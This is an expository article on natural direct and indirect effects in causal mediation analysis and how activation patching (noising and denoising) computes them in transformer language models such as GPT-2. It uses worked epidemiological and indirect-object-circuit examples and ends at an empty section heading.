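# Natural direct and indirect effects with many compositional mediators, and their use in attributing a neural network's output to its components

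## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods that divide the effect of a treatment on an outcome according to the routes the effect takes. For example, a drug may prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly by other means, such as making the blood less likely to clot. Blood pressure is then a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that affects the outcome. The analysis splits the drug's total effect into an indirect effect, which passes through blood pressure, and a direct effect, which does not.

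Epidemiologists often report such a split as a percentage. *The mediating effect of blood pressure between healthy lifestyles and stroke*, an analysis of 51,929 participants in the China Kadoorie Biobank, takes a healthy lifestyle as the treatment instead of a drug. Systolic pressure, the peak with each heartbeat, accounts for 44.7% of the association between healthy living and a lower risk of stroke, and diastolic pressure, the trough between beats, accounts for 37.8%. The two pressures rise and fall together, so even with only two mediators, these percentages can't be added. The study concludes that blood pressure accounts for about two-fifths of the association.

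Since about 2020, researchers have applied the same arithmetic to the insides of language models, programs that assign a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Changing a name in the text changes these probabilities. Part of that change passes through any given attention head, a small unit that carries information from one word to another, and the rest bypasses it. The question is whether the arithmetic that divides the drug's effect can also divide the change in the model's answer when there are hundreds of mediators. It may not, because heads add their outputs together, a larger share for one leaves less for the others, and some heads feed into others. But researchers can read and set every number inside a language model, which no physician can do with a patient.

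### Why researchers attribute behaviour to components

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys, in terms of mediation analysis, mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the workings of its parts. One of its examples is a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity or on a superficial correlate of toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The two mechanisms could look identical on a fixed set of test requests, but a refusal that depends on toxicity itself is much more likely to carry over safely to untested requests.

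Researchers also use attribution to check a hypothesis about a mechanism or to find where to edit a network. However, Mueller and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hase and colleagues that the places causal analysis identifies are not always the best places to edit.

Researchers have some choice in what to treat as a component. If the mediator is a whole layer of the network, the input's entire effect on the output passes through it. Replacing the layer's activation (the values it outputs on a given input) with its activation on another input then has the same result as changing the input, so the effect can't be divided into direct and indirect parts. Single neurons are much smaller units, but there are a great many of them, and n neurons form 2ⁿ − 1 possible non-empty sets. Attention heads are appealing largely because there are few enough to test one at a time.

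### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still study, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers. It adds a second vector to each token's vector to encode the token's position.

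The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector kept at each position, to which every later part of the network adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out much of this vocabulary in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In their account, the stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is the starting vector plus the sum of all the outputs so far, so a later layer can remove what an earlier one added only by adding its negative.

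GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Write xₗ for the residual stream after layer l, and h₁ to h₁₂ for the heads of that layer. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the layer as two equations, which for this model come to:

zₗ = xₗ₋₁ + h₁(xₗ₋₁) + … + h₁₂(xₗ₋₁)

xₗ = zₗ + MLPₗ(zₗ)

The term xₗ₋₁ at the front of the first equation is the skip connection, which passes the stream on unchanged. The architecture therefore gives every head a bypass, consisting of this term and the other eleven heads of the layer. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Only the attention heads move information from one position to another.

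They do it by weighted averaging. At position t a head computes a query vector q from the stream there, and for each position i up to and including t it computes a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The match between query and key gives a score, sᵢ = q·kᵢ/√d, where d is the length of these vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

Aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₜ))

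The head's output is the weighted average A₁v₁ + … + Aₜvₜ, multiplied by an output matrix. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses this formulation, which leaves out normalisation and the encoding of position.

The weights are positive and sum to one. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the last score from 0 to 2 changes the weights to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first token loses more than a third of its weight, although its own score does not change.

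After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a final matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a logit, which is an unbounded score, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often measure a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. As *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains, this equals the difference between the two log probabilities, because the softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total.

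The logit difference is also useful because, apart from the rescaling, it is a linear function of the final stream, so we can write it as a sum with one term for each component's output. Each term is exactly what that component adds directly. It excludes any effect the component has by changing the outputs of later components, which can be most of its effect.

"Compositional" can therefore mean several things in a transformer. Attention weights are compositional in the statistical sense because they are shares of a whole, and statisticians developed log-ratio methods for such data. The outputs of heads and MLPs are compositional because they are terms in a sum, the residual stream. Layers are compositional because they are functions applied in sequence, so what an early head adds to the stream can change a later head's queries, keys or values.

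### A forward pass as a causal model

Mediation analysis needs an exact statement of what causes what, and a structural causal model supplies one. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, each giving the variable's value as a function of its direct causes. For the drug, let D stand for taking it, B for blood pressure and S for stroke:

B = f(D, U)

S = g(D, B, V)

U and V stand for everything else that matters, such as diet, age and genes. An intervention replaces an equation with a constant. To find what would happen if a patient's pressure were 120, we replace the equation for B with B = 120 and solve for S. But nobody knows f or g or observes all of U and V, and a given patient at a given time either takes the drug or does not.

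A forward pass, one run of a network from tokens to logits, is also a structural causal model. Its variables are the activations, and its equations are the ones above with the trained weights filled in. Nothing corresponds to U and V, because the tokens and weights fix the logits completely. Randomness enters only afterwards, if the program samples the next token. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define deterministic models of this sort and note that the equations have a single solution whenever no variable depends on itself through a loop. A forward pass has no such loops. They also contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, where investigators can neither measure nor manipulate the small-scale variables with perfect precision.

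A counterfactual that cannot be observed for the patient can thus be computed for a network by running it again. The researcher runs the model on one input and records a head's output, then runs it on a different input with the recorded output in place of the one the head would have computed. This is called activation patching. The natural direct and indirect effects of mediation analysis are differences between the results of such runs.

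Geiger and colleagues begin by noting that, in an obvious sense, we already know the low-level causal facts about a neural network because we have all its equations, but these facts explain nothing to a human reader. GPT-2 small, for example, has over a hundred million weights. Attributing a network's output to its components is an attempt at a shorter explanation, which can be wrong even when every number used to produce it is right.

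### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence on how well attribution works comes from one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model can find it by choosing the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

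Over 100,000 examples, the mean logit difference between the right name and the other name was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. But the right name's mean probability was only 49%, so we can't conclude that the model nearly always produces it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the task because the answer is a single token and the model sometimes fails, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. This is presumably lower than 99.3% because the right name has to beat every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

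Patching needs a second input to compare with the first. The usual corrupted input keeps the template but substitutes three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the clue that singles out the right answer is missing. In mediation analysis terms, the clean input, a, is the treatment and the corrupted input, a′, is the baseline. The outcome is still the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

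Another way to corrupt the sentence is to swap the two names throughout, which gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". A name still occurs twice, so a head that only detects repetition behaves much the same in both runs. Patching that head will have little effect, even if the head is necessary, because an attribution score always depends on the pair of inputs being compared.

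Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. The circuit also contains heads that make the right answer less likely, and backup heads that take over the copying when an experimenter disables the name movers. When the researchers fixed every head outside the circuit at its average output over corrupted sentences, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They did not ablate the MLPs, so the result applies only to the heads, with the rest of the model in place.

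Vaidvanathan and colleagues returned to the same circuit with 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted sentences. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, at every position, with those from the corrupted run, the logit difference fell by 3.68 on average. Only heads move information between positions, and the last token ("to") is the same in both sentences, so patching all the heads makes the stream at the last position identical to the one in the corrupted run. The 3.68 is therefore the total effect of changing the input, which an attribution to heads has to divide among them.

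### Two assumptions

Medical researchers must make assumptions to divide an effect among its routes, and two of these look very different inside a network. One is that there is no unmeasured confounding. Suppose that people who eat a lot of salt have higher blood pressure, and also a higher risk of stroke for reasons unconnected with blood pressure. If the data don't include salt intake, researchers will attribute to blood pressure some of the harm that salt does by other routes. In a network, a researcher can store every activation, so the assumption seems to hold automatically. But an early head can still influence both a later head and the answer, even when its output is recorded.

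The other assumption, positivity, requires that any mediator value the analysis imposes could occur under the treatment it is combined with. If everyone who takes the drug ends up with a pressure below 140, no data can show what happens to a person who takes it and has a pressure of 170. In a network, a researcher can insert any activation into any run and compute the resulting logit difference. However, the inserted activation may put the network into a state that no sentence would produce, and it is then unclear how much the researcher can learn from the result about how the network handles real sentences.

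## Natural direct and indirect effects, and how patching computes them

A direct effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes and the mediator does not. To make this exact, we have to specify the value at which the mediator is held. One option is to set it to the same value for everyone. For the blood pressure drug, we could fix everyone's pressure at 120 and compare the outcome when everyone takes the drug with the outcome when nobody does. If Y(a, m) is the outcome under treatment a with the mediator at m, the controlled direct effect is Y(a, m) − Y(a′, m), which can be different for every m.

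The other option is to leave each person's mediator at the value it would have had without the treatment. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) calls the treatment's effect in this case the natural direct effect. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. His natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug he takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. But if we fix his aspirin at one tablet a day, the controlled direct effect is not zero.

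Some practical questions require the natural effect. If the manufacturer finds a way to remove the headaches, patients will take as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug, and this amount varies from person to person. Whether the drug would still work then depends on the average natural direct effect. The controlled effect assumes that everyone takes the same dose of aspirin.

The controlled direct effect also has no indirect counterpart, as *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* points out. Fixing the mediator blocks the indirect route, but there is no variable we can fix to block the direct one. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't generally give the indirect effect. Suppose a drug has no influence on blood pressure but works better in people whose pressure is low. If we fix everyone's pressure at a high value, the controlled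 direct effect will be smaller than the total effect, even though none of the total effect passes through blood pressure.

### An outcome that combines two treatments

The natural effects are defined using Y(a, M(a′)), the outcome under treatment a when the mediator takes the value it would have under the baseline a′. This is a nested counterfactual, because the answer to one "what if" question (what would the mediator have been under a′?) becomes part of another. The natural direct effect is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), averaged over people. The natural indirect effect, in Pearl's definition, is Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′). In the first term, the person doesn't get the treatment, but the mediator takes the value it would have had with treatment.

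According to Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) defined the direct effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* and called it "pure", and Pearl renamed it "natural". Robins and Greenland also showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

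To observe the nested outcome, we would withhold the treatment, record the mediator, return the person to the state he was in before the experiment, and then give the treatment while holding the mediator at the recorded value. Returning a person to an earlier state is usually impossible, for example because, as Robins and Richardson remark, the outcome might be death.

The third step takes no effort with a language model, because its weights do not change between runs and there is nothing to undo. Activation patching therefore follows the 1992 thought experiment step by step, with the corrupted input in place of the withheld treatment.

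### The mediation formula

Epidemiologists have to estimate the nested outcome from data in which each person appears under only one treatment. Pearl derived the expressions they use, now known as the mediation formula. In the simplest case they are:

natural direct effect = Σₘ [E(Y | a, m) − E(Y | a′, m)] × P(m | a′)

natural indirect effect = Σₘ E(Y | a′, m) × [P(m | a) − P(m | a′)]

E(Y | a, m) is the average outcome among people with treatment a and mediator value m, and P(m | a′) is the proportion of people with baseline treatment a′ whose mediator has value m. The first line is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by the mediator's distribution under the baseline. The second line keeps the treatment at the baseline and changes only the mediator's distribution. Both lines depend on assumptions about confounding.

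Suppose that 60% of people who don't take the drug have high blood pressure, compared with 20% of those who do. Without the drug, the risk of a stroke is 10% for people with high pressure and 4% for the rest. With the drug, the risks are 6% and 3%. In percentage points, the formula gives:

natural direct effect = (6 − 10) × 0.6 + (3 − 4) × 0.4 = −2.8

natural indirect effect = 10 × (0.2 − 0.6) + 4 × (0.8 − 0.4) = −2.4

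These add up to −5.2. But the overall risk is 7.6% without the drug and 3.6% with it, so the total effect is only −4.0. The sum overshoots the total because high pressure adds 6 points of risk in people who don't take the drug but only 3 in people who do, and the indirect effect above uses the 6. If we calculate the indirect effect among people on the drug instead, it is −1.2, which adds to the direct effect of −2.8 to give −4.0.

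Researchers who patch a network don't need the formula, because they can compute the nested outcome directly. For a given pair of inputs, the mediator has one value on the clean input and one on the corrupted input, so there is no distribution to sum over. They can then average the results over as many pairs as they like. An indirect effect measured at the baseline can still differ from one measured under the treatment.

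### The four runs

For one component and one pair of inputs, four runs supply everything we need. The logit differences in this table are invented.

| Run | Input | Component's activation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | clean | clean | 5 |
| Y(a′) | corrupted | corrupted | 1 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | corrupted | clean | 3 |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | clean | corrupted | 4 |

The total effect is Y(a) − Y(a′) = 5 − 1 = 4. There are two indirect effects and two direct effects:

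pure indirect effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 3 − 1 = 2

total indirect effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 5 − 4 = 1

pure direct effect = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) = 4 − 1 = 3

total direct effect = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) = 5 − 3 = 2

"Pure" means whatever we are not changing stays at its corrupted value, and "total" means it stays at its clean value. So the total indirect effect can be smaller than the pure one, despite its name.

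We can go from the corrupted run to the clean run by changing the component first and then everything else. The logit difference rises from 1 to 3, which is a pure indirect effect of 2, and then to 5, which is a total direct effect of 2. If we change everything else first, it rises from 1 to 4, a pure direct effect of 3, and then to 5, a total indirect effect of 1. Either way, the two effects add up to the total effect of 4. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, credit both sums to Robins and Greenland.

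No other pairing is sure to add up to the overall effect. Here the overall effect is 4, but the two pure effects add up to 5 and the two total effects to 3. Each sum is off by 1 because the component interacts with the rest of the model. This interaction also means that the component has no single share of the overall effect, since its share is 2/4 or 1/4 depending on the order of the changes.

Pearl's version of these sums uses only natural effects, but it measures one of them in the opposite direction. The natural direct effect of going from clean to corrupted is 3 − 5 = −2. Subtracting this from the natural indirect effect of going from corrupted to clean gives the total effect, 2 − (−2) = 4. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects measured in the same direction add up to the total.

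After a component is patched, the components downstream of it recompute their outputs. If a head in layer 5 affects the answer only by changing the output of a head in layer 9, that effect counts towards the layer 5 head's indirect effect. The direct effect covers every route that avoids the patched component, which for a single head means nearly the whole network. This direct effect differs from the term that the head adds directly to the logits.

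### Noising, denoising and a conflict of names

Interpretability researchers call the two patched runs denoising and noising. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to measure how much of the right answer the component can restore by itself. This is the pure indirect effect, which is 2 in the example. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to measure how much the model loses without the component's clean activation. This is the total indirect effect, which is 1 in the example.

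Measuring both takes nearly twice as many runs as measuring one. The two unpatched runs can be reused for every component, so for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, noising alone takes 146 runs per pair of inputs and both together take 290. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that noising is currently the default.

The term "natural indirect effect" can refer to what either denoising or noising measures. Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the treatment at the baseline, so denoising measures it if the corrupted input is the baseline. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the name for what noising measures and call Pearl's quantity the pure indirect effect. They explain in a footnote that they follow a convention from epidemiology and that noising is more common in practice. Other fields use the same convention, for example in *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), which is about discrimination by statistical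 models. An advantage of this convention is that the natural direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect.

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by using the longer names "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect". Mueller and colleagues instead define a single "indirect effect" as the output of a normal run minus the output with the mediator set to some other value. That value may come from another input, but it may also be zero or an average over many inputs, in which case the result is not a natural effect in either sense.

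The choice of baseline can cause confusion too. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, study how race influences the predictions of a transformer for tabular data. They use two datasets, one on urinary infections in young children and one on reoffending. They try to reduce this influence by steering, which means adding a vector to a layer's activations while the model runs. Their clean input is a person's actual record, and their corrupted input is the same record with the race changed, sometimes together with other features that a language model classifies as dependent on race.

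They use the clean input as the baseline, so they subtract the result of the clean run from that of every other run. Their natural indirect effect uses a clean run with the corrupted activation patched in, and their natural direct effect uses a corrupted run with the clean activation patched in. With the numbers in the table, their total effect would be 1 − 5 = −4, their natural indirect effect 4 − 5 = −1, and their natural direct effect 3 − 5 = −2. Apart from the sign, these are the total effect, total indirect effect and total direct effect defined above.

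Anderson and colleagues therefore use Pearl's definitions correctly, but for a change from clean to corrupted. Noising measures Pearl's natural indirect effect if the clean input is the baseline. So their direct and indirect effects need not add up to their total effect (−2 and −1 make −3, not −4). They report that steering significantly reduced the total effect in seven of eight settings, and that the reductions were mostly in the direct effect. Before comparing this with another paper's results, we would have to check which input each paper uses as its baseline.

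### The first large application to language models

Researchers had altered the activations of language models by 2018, but Mueller and colleagues credit Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with popularizing this kind of causal analysis. Vig and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 that carry gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the second ratio divided by the first, minus one, which here is about 93.

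They defined the natural effects as Pearl does, on the same scale and with the original sentence as the baseline. For the indirect effect of a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and gave the neuron the activation it has when the word is "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and kept the neuron at its "nurse" value.

The neuron experiments combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 sentences. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences from two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A likely continuation is "was caring" if "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. The treatment changed "she" to "he". The mediators were the heads' attention weights, whereas researchers now usually patch the heads' outputs.

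In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 112 for the professions and 0.25 for Winobias. A copy of the model with random weights had effects of 0.12 and 0.07, so most of the bias came from training. On Winobias, the effect generally increased with model size, reaching 1.05 in the largest GPT-2. These Winobias figures exclude sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the rest. With all sentences included, the figure for GPT-2 small falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

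A few components accounted for much of the effect. Patching 10 well-chosen heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as patching all 144, partly because many of the other heads reduced the effect. Patching about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching them all.

Vig and colleagues also found that the total effect on Winobias was close to the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects, which they called surprising in such a non-linear model. As the four runs show, the sum equals the total effect only if the pure and total indirect effects are equal. Vig and colleagues compared these two indirect effects for every head and every sentence, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00. The fit explained 78% of the variance, so the two were close on average but could differ in individual cases. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the agreement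 to the treatment, which changed a single pronoun and so altered the activations very little.

The sum of the heads' separate indirect effects was also close to the effect of patching all the heads at once, differing by 0.7% to 11.3% depending on the version of GPT-2. Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work mostly independently. For neurons in GPT-2 small, however, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3, the same as changing the word.

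They took this as evidence that neurons reinforce one another, but much of the gap could come from the use of ratios. Suppose each of 100 neurons multiplies the ratio of "he" to "she" by 1.04, regardless of the others. Their individual effects of 0.04 sum to 4. Together they multiply the ratio by 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, for a joint effect of about 49. The logit difference is the logarithm of such a ratio, and on that scale the 100 effects would add up exactly. The scale matters much less for the heads, because an effect of 0.25 as a ratio is 0.22 as a logarithm.

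## Interaction between one component and the rest of the model

A component has two indirect effects because its influence on the output can depend on the state of everything around it. In the four invented runs, the component is worth 2 when the rest of the model is in its corrupted state and 1 when the rest is in its clean state. The second figure minus the first is the mediated interaction:

mediated interaction = total indirect effect − pure indirect effect

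= [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))] − [Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)]

= (5 − 4) − (3 − 1) = −1

The total direct effect minus the pure direct effect is also −1, because it consists of the same four terms in a different order. We can therefore write the total effect using only pure effects, with the interaction as a third part:

total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + mediated interaction

4 = 2 + 3 − 1

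The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele published this three-way decomposition in 2013. A pure effect and a total effect also add up to 4, but only because the total effect includes the interaction.

In 2014 VanderWeele also split the pure direct effect in two, giving a four-way decomposition that requires a fixed reference value for the mediator. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets it out for mediators with any number of values. One part of the pure direct effect is the controlled direct effect at the reference value. The other, the reference interaction, is the change in the direct effect when the mediator moves from the reference value to M(a′). Zero is a sensible reference for aspirin tablets, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that it has no special meaning for an activation. If we choose M(a′) as the reference,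 the reference interaction is zero and three parts remain, which is all the four runs can supply.

### AND gates and OR gates

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, compare two ways in which damage to the body can lead to disease. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues. The reflux therefore has no pure indirect effect, and its whole effect is mediated interaction. High doses of radiation permanently damage the gonads, which causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, so the radiation has a pure indirect effect.

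The reflux example works like an AND gate, whose output is on only if both inputs are on. An OR gate's output is on if at least one input is on. Heimersheim and Nanda use these gates to explain why noising and denoising can disagree. Suppose a head and its bypass each carry a signal that is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. The table shows the results if the model combines the signals by AND, OR or averaging.

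| Rule | Y(a′) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a) | Pure indirect | Total indirect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Denoising the head has no effect with an AND gate, because the bypass is still corrupted, and noising it has no effect with an OR gate, because the bypass is still clean. A researcher who uses only one method will therefore score a head that matters as zero in one of these two cases.

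*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* cites an example by Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates certain proteins in the body and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone, so the pure direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour. They expect AND structures where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where the model has backup heads. Backups are usually imperfect. They cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which later components made up for about 70% of what an experimenter had removed. Noising would then record the remaining 30% or so, which is often enough for a researcher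 to notice the component but not to judge the size of its effect.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that noising can recover every input to an AND gate but not every input to an OR gate, and that the reverse is true of denoising. Both methods recover the inputs to what they call an ADDER gate, which sums its inputs. They therefore propose running both and comparing the results. A connection that appears only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only under denoising to an OR gate, and one that appears under both to an ADDER gate.

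This sorting depends on the threshold for counting an effect. If the threshold for noising is stricter than the threshold for denoising, some inputs to an ADDER will look like inputs to an OR gate. Chen and colleagues introduce a misalignment score to detect this problem. The mediated interaction avoids it because the interaction is a quantity with no threshold, and can take any value between and beyond those of the ideal gates.

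### Why every component has a bypass

A component with no bypass, such as a whole layer, has zero interaction. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream gives every head and every MLP a bypass.

Let h be the component's output on the clean input, and r the sum of everything else that enters the stream at the same point. For a head, r consists of the skip connection and the other heads of the layer. For an MLP it is the skip connection alone. (In models such as Pythia, which run the heads and the MLP of a layer side by side, a head's bypass also includes the MLP.) Let h′ and r′ be the same quantities on the corrupted input. The stream then has the following value in each run:

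clean: r + h

corrupted: r′ + h′

denoising: r′ + h

noising: r + h′

Later layers receive only the sum of h and r. If they process it non-linearly, the effect of changing h will generally depend on r. The earlier stream affects both h and r, which makes it a "recanting witness", a variable that influences the outcome both through the mediator and through other paths.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that every noising study has contained interaction effects, whether or not the researchers measured them. The noising score does always include an interaction term, since by definition it equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. But that term can be zero, and its size depends on the model and the two inputs.

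### Interaction as curvature

Write Ψ for the function that turns the stream at this point into the logit difference. It includes every later layer. The interaction is:

Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′) − Ψ(r′ + h) + Ψ(r′ + h′)

Suppose, for example, that the stream is a single number that equals 0 on the corrupted input, and that on the clean input the component adds 1 and the bypass adds 3. If Ψ(z) = 2z, the interaction is 8 − 6 − 2 + 0 = 0. If Ψ(z) = z², it is 16 − 9 − 1 + 0 = 6. This 6 is the second derivative of z², which is 2 everywhere, multiplied by the two changes, 1 and 3.

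AND and OR gates can also be described as curves. Suppose z starts at 0 and the component and the bypass each add 1 to it. A function that stays at 0 until z reaches 1 and then rises acts as an AND gate, because the output rises only when both changes are made. This curve bends upwards, so the interaction is positive. A function that rises until z reaches 1 and then stays level acts as an OR gate, because either change alone brings the output to its maximum. This curve bends downwards, so the interaction is negative.

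A real stream has hundreds of dimensions, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the same relation holds. Let δ_M = h − h′ be the change in the component's output and δ_B = r − r′ the change in its bypass. Start from the corrupted stream, add a fraction s of δ_M and a fraction t of δ_B, and call the resulting logit difference g(s, t). As s and t go from 0 to 1, the stream covers a parallelogram with the four runs at its corners. The two indirect effects are changes in g along opposite edges:

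pure indirect effect = g(1, 0) − g(0, 0)

total indirect effect = g(1, 1) − g(0, 1)

Each of these is the integral over s of the slope of g in the s direction, with t = 0 for the pure effect and t = 1 for the total effect. To get the difference between them, we need to know how much that slope changes as t goes from 0 to 1. The rate of this change is the mixed second derivative of g, so we integrate it over both s and t. The result is:

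interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ (the matrix of its second derivatives), averaged over the parallelogram. The interaction is therefore an average second derivative in the directions of the two changes. The proof requires Ψ to be smooth, which it is in these models because softmax, layer normalisation and the usual MLP functions (such as GELU) are smooth.

An upper limit follows directly:

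|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K

‖δ_M‖ and ‖δ_B‖ are the lengths of the two changes, and K is the greatest curvature of Ψ in any direction at any point of the parallelogram. The interaction is zero if the change of input leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if Ψ is additively separable on the parallelogram, meaning that changing the component has the same effect whatever the value of the bypass. The simplest case is a function that is affine there (linear plus a constant). The interaction is zero in all these cases even if Ψ isn't smooth.

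The formula gives only an upper bound on the interaction. Two large changes may not interact at all if no later component combines them. For six heads of the indirect object circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved the patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, which matches the formula if the curvature stays about the same along the way. Bringing the two inputs closer together would instead shrink both changes, and halving both would cut the interaction to about a quarter.

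Ψ also depends on how the output is measured. Effects that interact when the output is measured as a ratio may add up when it is measured as the logarithm of that ratio, as with the neurons that Vig and colleagues studied.

### How far the two rankings differ

If the interaction were always small, it would hardly matter whether researchers used noising or denoising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all the heads of a model by each indirect effect. They compared the two lists using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the lists are unrelated.

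In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the two inputs differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the indirect object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. It was 0.603 on the gender bias task of Vig and colleagues and 0.513 on Greater-Than. Greater-Than uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. The corrupted version changes 32 to 01.

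Agreement was worse in some larger models. It fell to 0.15 for indirect objects in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL, so the two lists have almost nothing in common in those cases.

A low correlation between two rankings of the heads can exaggerate their disagreement, since most heads have little effect on any one task. On the indirect object task with unrelated names, the heads that rank 32nd and 129th by pure indirect effect differ by only 0.018 in logit difference, so a tiny interaction is enough to reorder the almost one hundred heads between them. Changes among the top heads matter more, because those heads are the ones used to find a circuit, and on this task they do change places.

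Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in 129 transformers compiled with Tracr and found that it was mostly absent. Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers use its output to test circuit-finding methods because they know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of the transformers, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

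In models compiled by Tracr, noising and denoising nearly always agree, because Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own directions of the residual stream and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component can interact with its bypass only if a single operation uses both, for example to compare two counts. A method that finds the right circuit in these models has been tested almost entirely on cases where noising and denoising agree, so it may do much worse on a trained model.

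### The heads of the indirect object circuit

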